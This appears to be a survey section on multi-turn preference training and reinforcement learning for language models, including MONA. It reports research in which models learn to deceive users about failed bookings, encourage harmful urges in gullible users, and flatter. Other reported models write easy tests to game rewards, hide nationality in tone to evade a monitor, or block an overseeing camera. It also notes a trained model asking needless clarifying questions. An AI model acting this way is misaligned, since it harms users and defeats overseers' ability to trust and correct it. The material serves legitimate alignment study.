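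*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the earlier replies in the dataset, which came from another policy. When people use the trained model, the conversation history contains the model's own replies, which may be unlike any in its training data. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift. For example, a model trained only on dialogues with short, correct replies gets no practice at recovering from a long, mistaken one.

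Training only the last reply also does not account for the effects of earlier replies. In the clarifying-question example, it would improve the answer that follows the user's explanation but would never reinforce the decision to ask.

Tests on recorded dialogues can miss both problems. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates static tests, in which the model completes a fixed history, from interactive ones, in which its reply changes the input it gets next. A clarifying question can help only in an interactive test, where it can be answered.

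Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, trains on conversations that the current policy takes part in:

1. The policy talks with a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The program returns to a randomly chosen turn, samples a second reply there and lets the conversation run to the end again.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. The program adjusts the policy so that its log-ratios for the two replies differ by an amount proportional to the difference in scores.

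If s is the conversation before the chosen turn, y and y′ are the two replies, R and R′ are the scores, and π_t is the policy that generated the data, the loss for one pair is

((1/η) log[π(y|s) / π_t(y|s)] − (1/η) log[π(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s)] − (R − R′))²

where η sets how far the policy moves. The derivation resembles DPO's. Let Q(s, y) be the average final score when the policy gives reply y and then carries on as before. The best new policy that stays close to π_t is proportional to π_t(y|s) exp(ηQ(s, y)). This is the one-step solution with Q in place of the reward and 1/η in place of β. The unknown normalising constant cancels when we subtract one reply's log-ratio from the other's.

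Q is unknown, but the score of one complete conversation is an unbiased estimate of it. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, and the two sampled replies are a question and a guess. The difference in scores is 1 in 45% of pairs, 0 in 50% and −1 in 5%. The average is 0.4, the gap between the two success rates of 0.9 and 0.5. Minimising squared error fits this average, so randomness in the user's replies averages out over many pairs. If the policy starts by asking half the time and η is 10, one round of perfect fitting raises the probability of asking to 98%.

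The second step needs a simulated user, because a real person would remember the first version of the conversation.

In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-it, an openly available model, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B-it playing the user. GPT-4 compared the results with the untrained model's replies. The baselines in the table use the same loss as REFUEL, which makes it possible to separate the effect of realistic histories from the effect of planning ahead. The figures are win rates in per cent:

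| Histories in training | Replies trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| From the current policy | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Recorded | Any turn | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| From the current policy (REFUEL) | Any turn | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each change adds about 2.7 points to the average, and together they add 5.1. The separate gains are small compared with the noise, because a single win rate over 500 test conversations has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The pattern across turns is clearer. Last-reply training on recorded histories does best at the first turn and falls below the untrained model by the fifth, while REFUEL improves as the conversation goes on.

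REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model also beat the 70-billion-parameter one in long conversations, by 4.2 points at turn four and 3.2 at turn five. The larger model led at each of the first three turns and had the higher average, 61.2% to the smaller model's 56.6%.

In a second experiment, the user's messages came from a dataset and did not depend on what the model wrote, so only the model's own earlier replies could differ between training and use. On UltraInteract, a set of complex reasoning tasks, switching last-reply training from recorded to current histories raised the win rate from 70.4% to 73.4%, and REFUEL reached 79.6%. Training any turn from recorded histories gave only 34.4%, so planning ahead can evidently make results worse when the histories are unrealistic.

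Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL does nearly as well as any policy that its training conversations cover. After enough rounds, the shortfall is at most of the order of

H √(C_s C_y ε)

where H is the number of turns and ε is the average squared error of the fit. C_y is the largest ratio between how often the better policy and the training policy give the same reply, and C_s is the corresponding ratio for reaching the same history. Coverage compounds over turns as it does over tokens. If the better policy gives each good reply ten times as often, it reaches a particular fifth-turn history up to 10,000 times as often. The user's messages don't add to this ratio, because the user responds to a given history in the same way under both policies.

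### Comparing whole conversations

REFUEL needs a reward model that can score a conversation, whereas Lang and colleagues use comparisons between two complete conversations that start from the same prompt. They don't assume that the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Seeing a whole conversation can make clear the purpose of a move that looks bad on its own. For instance, a seller may open with a very high price as part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

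Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that a judge prefers a conversation by policy π to one by policy π′. The goal is a policy with at least an even chance against every other, which is the von Neumann winner of dueling bandits applied to conversations. With a penalty for leaving the reference policy μ, the objective becomes

P_α(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − α KL(π ‖ μ) + α KL(π′ ‖ μ)

where α has the role that β had before. The KL divergence covers whole conversations, and it equals the expected sum of the divergences at each of the model's turns. The user's messages again have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel.

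The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), improves a policy by playing it against itself:

π_{t+1}(y|s) ∝ μ(y|s)^(αη) π_t(y|s)^(1−αη) exp(ηQ(s, y))

Here Q is the chance that a conversation continuing with reply y beats one by the current policy, minus the penalties from that turn on. The current policy's conversation starts from the original prompt, so the conversation containing y is compared with ones that differ from it starting at the first reply.

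Suppose a judge always prefers a successful conversation to a failed one and otherwise picks at random. A conversation with the clarifying question then beats one with a guess 70% of the time, and asking gives a win probability 0.2 higher than guessing, whether the opponent asks or guesses. If the reference policy asks half the time and α is 0.1, MTPO converges to a policy that asks with odds of e² to 1, or about 88% of the time.

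Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the unique policy that is its own best opponent, known as a Nash equilibrium. After t rounds, the divergence from it is at most

32HQ_max² / (α²(t + 1))

where Q_max bounds the size of the Q-values. For ten turns, α = 0.1 and Q_max = 1, it takes about 320,000 rounds to bring this bound down to 0.1. The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for every possible history, so it gives little idea of how fast a neural network would learn.

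Education Dialogue was built to test the method. In it, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work, which the teacher doesn't know in advance. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the comparisons for training and for the main evaluation.

The one-turn baseline used comparisons of two replies at the same point in a conversation, with instructions to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Multi-turn RLHF instead fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to comparisons of complete conversations. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher and Gemini as the judge, multi-turn RLHF beat one-turn RLHF 82% of the time, and a variant of MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF 86% of the time. With a 770-million-parameter teacher, the figures were 55% and 71%.

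Another baseline let both conversations run to the end before the judge compared the two replies. This should have corrected the labels, but a model trained on them with RLHF won only 48.5% of comparisons against the first one-turn version, as judged by a smaller model. Lang and colleagues suspect that such labels become biased as training changes the policy, since a question may deserve a much higher score once the model has learned to use the answer.

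In another test, a model acted as a car dealer trying to get a high price. Reinforcement learning on the sale prices scored 58.4. Trained instead on a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO scored 58.6 and RLHF scored 53.2. The results are encouraging for training on comparisons alone, but both tests used small models and simulated partners, with no human judges.

### Simulated futures and slower feedback

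Another option is to keep one-step training but change how replies are scored. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates the next few turns after each candidate reply, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. It scores each simulated conversation for task success, brevity and engagement, and uses the average as the reply's reward. Ordinary DPO or PPO can then use this reward.

One of their cases closely matches the clarifying-question example. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately and assumes the user also wants to remove punctuation and common words. The other asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on a check of the solution, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher.

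After training with this reward, a Llama-3.1-8B model solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems over several turns. Before training, it had solved 11.0%, or 12.5% with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The researchers also asked 201 people to write documents with an assistant. Compared with the base model, the trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, so the benefit wasn't limited to simulated users.

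The trained model also asks unnecessary questions. On a separate test with ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16.3% for the base model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. If asking a needless question counts as heavily as failing to ask a needed one, the training improves results overall only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous.

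Simulating how a conversation would continue after every reply takes a lot of computation, and real feedback on whole conversations is much scarcer than feedback on single replies. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) proposes a compromise that nests one contextual bandit inside another. The inner bandit chooses each reply and learns from quick ratings. The outer bandit chooses which version of the inner bandit's policy to use and learns from a rating of the whole conversation.

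In the five-turn experiment, the upper bandit received a description of the user, such as "Child" or "Expert", and chose how much weight the lower policy gave to helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model then judged whether that user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Choosing the weights for each user worked better than any single setting. Optimising each reply separately led to harmful answers that were rated acceptable individually but spoiled the conversation.

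This arrangement saves data because the upper bandit has little left to learn. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, quick feedback determined 49 of them well, which reduced the slow feedback needed by about 98%.

Its weakness is that the upper bandit chooses only once before it receives the result. It could learn that beginners benefit from a policy that asks more questions, but it can't react when a request becomes ambiguous in the third turn. The lower policy can react, but it learns from immediate ratings, which favour guessing. Rastogi and colleagues leave policies that track a changing state to future work.

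### Tools and partly hidden states

A model that searches the web, runs a program or presses a button on a screen also receives text or images that it did not produce. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compare this situation with ordinary preference training:

| | Preference training | Training a tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | A single prompt | A changing world that the model sees only in part |
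| Action | Text | Text, or a command that a tool carries out |
| After the action | The episode ends | A new state follows, partly at random |
| Reward | One score for the response | Rewards for progress, for completing the task, or for both |
| Objective | Expected score | Expected discounted sum of rewards |

In their terms, the left-hand column is a degenerate Markov decision process (MDP) with one step. The right-hand column is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the model receives an observation instead of the full state. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the example of a simulated online shop. The observation is the current web page and the shopping instruction, and the action is a search or a click. Because one page doesn't show everything that matters, the policy chooses each action based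 on the whole history of pages and actions.

A hidden state can make a deterministic computer look random. Suppose a program has a bug in one of two files, and the prompt gives no clue which. Opening a file always shows the same contents, but the prompt and the model's own text don't determine those contents, so the tool's output can't be treated as part of a fixed transition.

The table makes the two kinds of training look more different than they sometimes are. Zhang and colleagues treat ordinary text as leaving the environment unchanged. This fits a model's private reasoning, but when a model asks a user a question, the answer becomes the next observation. The paper's formula also allows rewards at intermediate steps, but many agents receive only one reward.

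In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained models to operate phone apps, call tools, write code and move objects around a simulated house. A run could take tens of steps, and the only reward came at the end, for completing the task. They trained the models with GRPO, treating each run as one long response.

They found that randomly varying single actions explores such tasks poorly, because two taps at different points on the same button usually have the same result. They therefore had the model write a short strategy before each action and added more randomness to the strategy than to the action. On a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best standard method succeeded on 64% of attempts, and theirs succeeded on 73%.

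### Treating a whole run as one action

If a run gets a single score, we can still describe it in the language of bandits, with the run as the action and the final score as the reward. The plain policy gradient survives this change. Write h_t for the history before step t, a_t for the model's action and o_{t+1} for what comes back. Then, for a given prompt,

log p(run) = Σ_t log π(a_t|h_t) + Σ_t log P(o_{t+1}|h_t, a_t)

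The second sum describes the user or the tools. It doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero, and REINFORCE has the same form as before:

(R − b) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|h_t)

As before, the policy gradient includes only the model's own tokens, so computing it doesn't require the probabilities of tokens from users or tools. The average reward of other runs can still serve as the baseline.

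Random variation in what the user or tool returns makes the gradient noisier, but the errors average out over many samples, as they do when training penalizes correct steps in a failed solution.

The environment's probabilities also cancel when we compare two policies on the same recorded run. Liu and colleagues show that the ratio of the run's probabilities under the two policies is the product of the ratios for the model's own actions. As with long responses, this product can become extremely large or small, so they consider importance sampling impractical for long tasks.

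The bandit description fails if "one action" means that the model can choose the whole run in advance, because a clarifying question helps only if the model reads the reply before answering. Fixed text that asks the question and then answers one of the two meanings has the right meaning for only half of users. It succeeds for 90% of those, so its overall success rate is 45%, which is worse than guessing without asking.

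The model chooses a rule for responding to whatever comes back from a user or tool, and there are far more possible rules than possible runs. If a search can return 1,000 different results and the model has ten possible next actions, there are 10,000 possible runs (one result and one action) but 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, because a rule assigns an action to every result.

Liu and colleagues face the same problem when they try to simulate an agent's runs from old data. Methods from robotics generate all the observations and actions of a run together, but a language model has to read each observation before it can act. Liu and colleagues therefore have the model and the simulated environment take turns.

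The exact solution of the one-step problem also fails. In the earlier example, search query A leads to a reward of 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, while query B always leads to 1. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, weighting each complete run by exp(r/β) would put 99.9% of the probability on runs in which query A finds the document. No policy can achieve this, because query A finds the document only one time in five.

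DPO relies on that solution, which is why it favoured the worse query in this example. REFUEL applies it one turn at a time, with the average future score in place of the reward. The log-ratios then measure how good a reply is on average, and the score from a single lucky conversation is only a noisy estimate of that average.

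## Effects on users and on future prompts

Even a score for a whole conversation usually arrives before most of its consequences. A customer rates a shopping assistant when the chat ends, not when the television arrives. In the one-step model this makes no difference, because nothing after the response matters, the standard of judgement stays fixed, and responses have no effect on later prompts. In practice, these assumptions can fail in different ways:

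- The rater can't yet see the consequences. An assistant tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer gives the chat five stars. The set that arrives doesn't have it.
- The response changes what the user wants or believes. A student shows a chatbot a weak essay every week and gets praise every time. By June she thinks her essays are good and gives a thumbs-down to any criticism.
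- The deployed model changes which prompts arrive. A homework assistant hands out finished answers, so students who want explanations stop using it. Its successor trains on requests from the students who stayed.

Waiting for the delivery would correct the customer's rating, but waiting wouldn't correct the student's, because her standards have changed in the meantime. Even if every rating in the homework example were accurate, the successor would still learn from an unrepresentative group of students.

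### Ratings before and after the outcome

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that guess too hopeful. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a model for raising expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated online shop. Each case had three products, each with a price and eight other features. The assistant could look up every feature, but the customer had to ask the assistant about them.

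The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 had a utility of 0.8.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In the standard condition, it compared them without being told how the purchases had turned out. In the hindsight condition, it was first told whether the chosen product met the requirement.

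When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the immediate comparisons with PPO, the simulated customers became steadily more satisfied while their true utility fell below zero. In one case, the trained model claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight comparisons raised both satisfaction and utility.

Two hundred people then shopped with assistants trained from Llama-3-8B. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after the chat, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The regret rate measures how often buyers chose to return the product.

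| Feedback used in training | Rating after the chat | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally after the chat, so a test that used only those ratings would have missed the difference.

The study made hindsight easy, because participants found out within minutes whether an imaginary purchase met one requirement. Nobody can check career advice that quickly, so the method uses a simulator to generate outcomes. The simulator determines whether a product suits the customer without using the assistant's claims, so a lie can change what the customer buys but not how well the product turns out to work. Errors in the simulator could still do harm. If its outcomes are too favorable to one brand, for example, training will reward assistants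 that recommend that brand.

Hindsight feedback fits within the one-step model, because the reward for a response can be defined as the average rating it gets after the outcome is known. Suppose a lie about the television is rated 4.5 immediately and 1.5 after delivery, while the truth is rated 3 both times. If the reference policy lies half the time and β = 1, the optimal policy lies 82% of the time under immediate ratings and 18% under hindsight ratings.

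### Whose judgement counts

Hindsight helps only if the person is a better judge later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the AI system can change how the person judges. It extends the MDP with a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change both θ and the state of the world.

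In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now score this at −100. Once he has seen the material, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores more of it at +100. The total depends on which version of Bob does the scoring:

| Whose judgement counts | Shown once | Shown twice | Shown three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 | 0 | 100 |
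| Bob's at the end | 100 | 200 | 300 |

We couldn't decide which row to use by collecting more data about Bob. If the material were a good education that Bob resisted at first, many people would choose the last row, even though the numbers would be the same.

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF most resembles the last row, because labellers judge a response after reading it. A persuasive response can therefore earn a high score from a labeller whose mind it has just changed, even if the episode ends there. One-step training doesn't remove this incentive, though it does remove the one in the middle row, where the system accepts a loss now to make Bob easier to please later.

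They compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. Under the strictest, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would find it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. A tutor or therapist could easily fail the same test, even though people go to them in order to change.

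### Training on users' approval

Paid labellers usually judge responses to other people's requests. Developers can also train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users for only one or two turns, and the researchers then trained it on the users' ratings.

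Some users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges and approved when it encouraged those urges. Others asked the model to book travel with a tool that always failed, and they couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged violence and drug use in the therapy chats and falsely claimed that bookings had gone through.

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The background text for these users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' drug use and to behave properly with everyone else.

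The one-step solution suggests why such a small share is enough. Because we can solve for each prompt separately, the best response to a gullible user doesn't depend on how many gullible users there are, although learning it takes longer when there are few. Suppose gullible users give the harmful reply a reward of 0.9 and a sensible reply 0.3, while other users give them 0.1 and 0.8. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the harmful reply 1% of the time, the optimal policy gives it to gullible users 80% of the time and to the others about once in 100,000 conversations. If the prompts contained no hint about the user, the optimal policy would almost never give the harmful reply to anyone.

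The countermeasures did not work reliably. Adding safety data had little effect in the therapy chats, even when it made up to 75% of the training examples. In the booking task, removing conversations that a second model classified as harmful stopped the lies, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

The researchers designed the simulated users' behaviour, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit them, if they exist and can be identified from their messages. Most of the tasks tested only whether the model would seek approval from users as they were. In one other task, the model learned to push undecided users towards harmful actions, which is closer to changing what they want, but Williams and colleagues describe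 that setup as unrealistic.

#### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. Users complained of flattery, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the model also endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI soon withdrew the update.

According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, the company said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

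*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem and that some human testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because it had done well in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new model. OpenAI says the measures it uses in those tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a test that counts their ratings will favour the same behaviour as the training did.

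This account is OpenAI's own early diagnosis, and the company didn't report an experiment that separated the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't show that the flattery changed what users wanted.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when users later regret a conversation, but it could make things worse when a model can change its users, because someone who has come to depend on praise may stay satisfied for years.

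### Future prompts and retraining

When prompts come from a stored set, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, responses don't affect later prompts within the same training run. But they can affect the prompts used in later runs, because each released model affects who keeps using the product and what they ask, and developers may use those requests to train the next model.

Responses that drive some users away can distort the data even if no model learns to exploit this effect. Suppose 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones. The developer trains the model to give brief answers, and before each retraining, 30% of the remaining users who want detail leave. The share of users who want brief answers rises to 68% after one round, 75% after two and 90% after five. Average satisfaction also rises, although nobody's answers have improved.

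Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. They wanted to know when a learner would start to exploit such changes. In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

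| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. An agent trained only on immediate rewards should defect, and agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost always did.

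The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on immediate rewards, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating.

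Cooperation here means any behaviour that gives up reward now to get better inputs later, and such behaviour can be harmful. Developers run a similar outer loop when they test several versions of a model and release the one with the best ratings. Suppose the reward model gives cooking answers a score of 5 and equally good tax answers a score of 2. This gap is harmless within one training run, but it can mislead developers when they compare versions. If users ask equal numbers of cooking and tax questions, the first version averages 3.5. A second version answers cooking questions equally well but scores only 1.5 on tax, and many people with tax questions give up. If 80% of its prompts are then about cooking, it averages 4.3, and the developer releases the worse model.

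Comparing both versions on the same prompts avoids this mistake. On the original mix, the second version scores 3.25 and loses. But a fixed set of prompts gradually stops matching what people ask.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on what the service showed them. Adding population-based training made click predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the result shows only that population-based training can amplify them. When recommenders trained with and without it were compared at the same accuracy, it produced larger shifts only above 60% accuracy.

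The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that a different learner gets any later benefit of its actions. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation.

An outer loop isn't always necessary. The researchers also trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and gave future rewards no weight. In three of five runs, the agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, even though defecting would earn more whatever the last move was. When past actions affect the context, a learner can misjudge even immediate rewards.

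### The safety argument for short horizons

One-step training may also have an advantage for safety, because it doesn't reward a model for what a response brings about later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this argument at Google DeepMind. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Training makes a response more likely only if that response gets a good score.
2. The score doesn't depend on anything that happens after the response.
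3. A response therefore earns nothing for improving the model's later prospects, for example by making a user easier to please or by disabling a check.
4. A model is less likely to learn plans that training doesn't reward.
5. People can judge a single response more reliably than a long plan, so the bad behaviour that remains is easier to catch.

Step 1 describes a single training run. If developers choose between finished models by their ratings or popularity, that choice also rewards long-term effects.

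Step 2 holds when the developer gets the score from a labeller who reads one response and rates it. It fails for hindsight ratings, simulated conversations and rewards for completing a task, because these are designed to include later events.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but it doesn't cover influence on the person who is about to give the score. In the therapy experiment, a single reply was enough to earn approval for harmful encouragement. A score that leaves out later benefits also leaves out later harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes users trust the site less. A system that maximises today's clicks will use clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive for some kinds of influence, but it also keeps the later harm from other kinds out of the score.

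Step 4 moves from what the objective rewards to what the trained model pursues, and these can differ. Before preference training starts, a language model has already learned from a great deal of human text about plans and ambitions. If it already tends to pursue a long-term aim, one-step training doesn't necessarily remove that tendency, because it can leave the tendency unrewarded without penalising it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this point and cite a 2020 critique by Richard Ngo, who doubted the value of short-sighted training partly because a model may learn to plan for itself. They claim only that training no longer gives the model a reason to learn such plans.

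Step 5 is a practical judgement that depends on the task. Most people can see what is wrong with a reply that encourages drug use, but it is harder to tell whether a travel assistant that mentions bad weather in New York is being helpful or hiding a failed booking.

There is little direct evidence on how horizon length affects language models. When Williams and colleagues trained models over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. But training was unstable, so the result may only show that their method was bad at learning long plans.

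### MONA

A model that ignores the future completely would be of little use for long tasks. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, tries to get foresight from an overseer instead of from later rewards. At each step, the model maximises

r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the current situation, a is the model's action, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may be a person or another model, but must not use the action's observed consequences. Training at each step is then a one-step problem, even though the task as a whole has many steps.

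In the clarifying-question example, an overseer who predicts that asking will work better than guessing can train the model to ask more often, even though the model never gets a reward for the final success. If the overseer doesn't expect the question to help, the model won't learn to ask it.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which they define as an unwanted strategy that needs at least two of its steps to earn a high total reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can earn more by controlling any later state or reward. They prove that under MONA, an action can earn more only through its effect on the current step's state, immediate reward and approval.

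#### Three tests

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. One reward measured whether the tests were correct, and a second, with ten times the weight, measured how many of them the code passed. Neither measured whether the tests covered the whole problem.

Suppose the model can write easy tests or thorough ones, all of them correct, and its code passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the reward for the test-writing step to the reward for the code, which gives 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for easy tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough ones. MONA trains the test-writing step on its own reward alone, which is 0.1 either way. This removes the incentive to write easy tests without creating one to write thorough tests.

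In ten runs of each method, the models trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. They earned more measured reward than the MONA models but did worse on a separate set of good tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had instructed the starting model to program badly, which they believe affected learning in subtle ways.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only its summary to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

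The ordinarily trained model reached scores that are impossible without using nationality, but the monitor found almost no sign of this. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's accuracy stayed at about the best level possible without that information.

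The monitor mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, where an agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole, but the agent can get both boxes in by first blocking the camera with one of them. With good approval scores and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but there was still a horizon at which it did well without blocking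 the camera.

These experiments show that the method can work, but the researchers designed each one to contain a multi-step trick. The two experiments with language models had only two steps, so they give little evidence about long tasks in ordinary office work.

#### The cost in performance

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximise the total. The loss is welcome if the extra reward comes from cheating, but harmful if it comes from a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol first looked like a blunder to expert players. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

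How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would get, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval equals the future reward an expert would get, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore improve on its overseer by choosing, at each step, the action the overseer rates highest.

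They proposed MONA for systems more capable than the models of early 2025, and for cases in which even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the models of that time, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking in them.

#### Objections and replies

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The model could also flatter the overseer to gain approval. Farquhar and colleagues reply that developers should make each step small enough to judge accurately and use other methods to improve those judgements. This may be hard with a very capable model, since even a short message can persuade someone.

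Work on hindsight poses a more direct challenge. Liang and colleagues found that ratings were more reliable when the rater knew the outcome, but under MONA the overseer may not use the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of hindsight in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result of that decision became the summary's approval score. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this improved the frozen model's decisions.

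The two results are compatible. In the shop, the outcome measured what the customer wanted, so learning the outcome exposed the lie. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded what the developer wanted to prevent. Hindsight helps when people can recognise a bad outcome once they see it, but it is risky when a bad strategy produces an outcome that looks good.

Retraining could also weaken MONA over time. An overseer who approves plans without knowing their results will make mistakes, and a sensible developer would want to correct those mistakes by checking which plans succeeded. If a plan succeeded by blocking a camera and nobody noticed, the corrected overseer will approve similar plans in the next round. Each training run would still optimize only one step ahead, but the sequence of runs would reward the same trick that ordinary reinforcement learning does.
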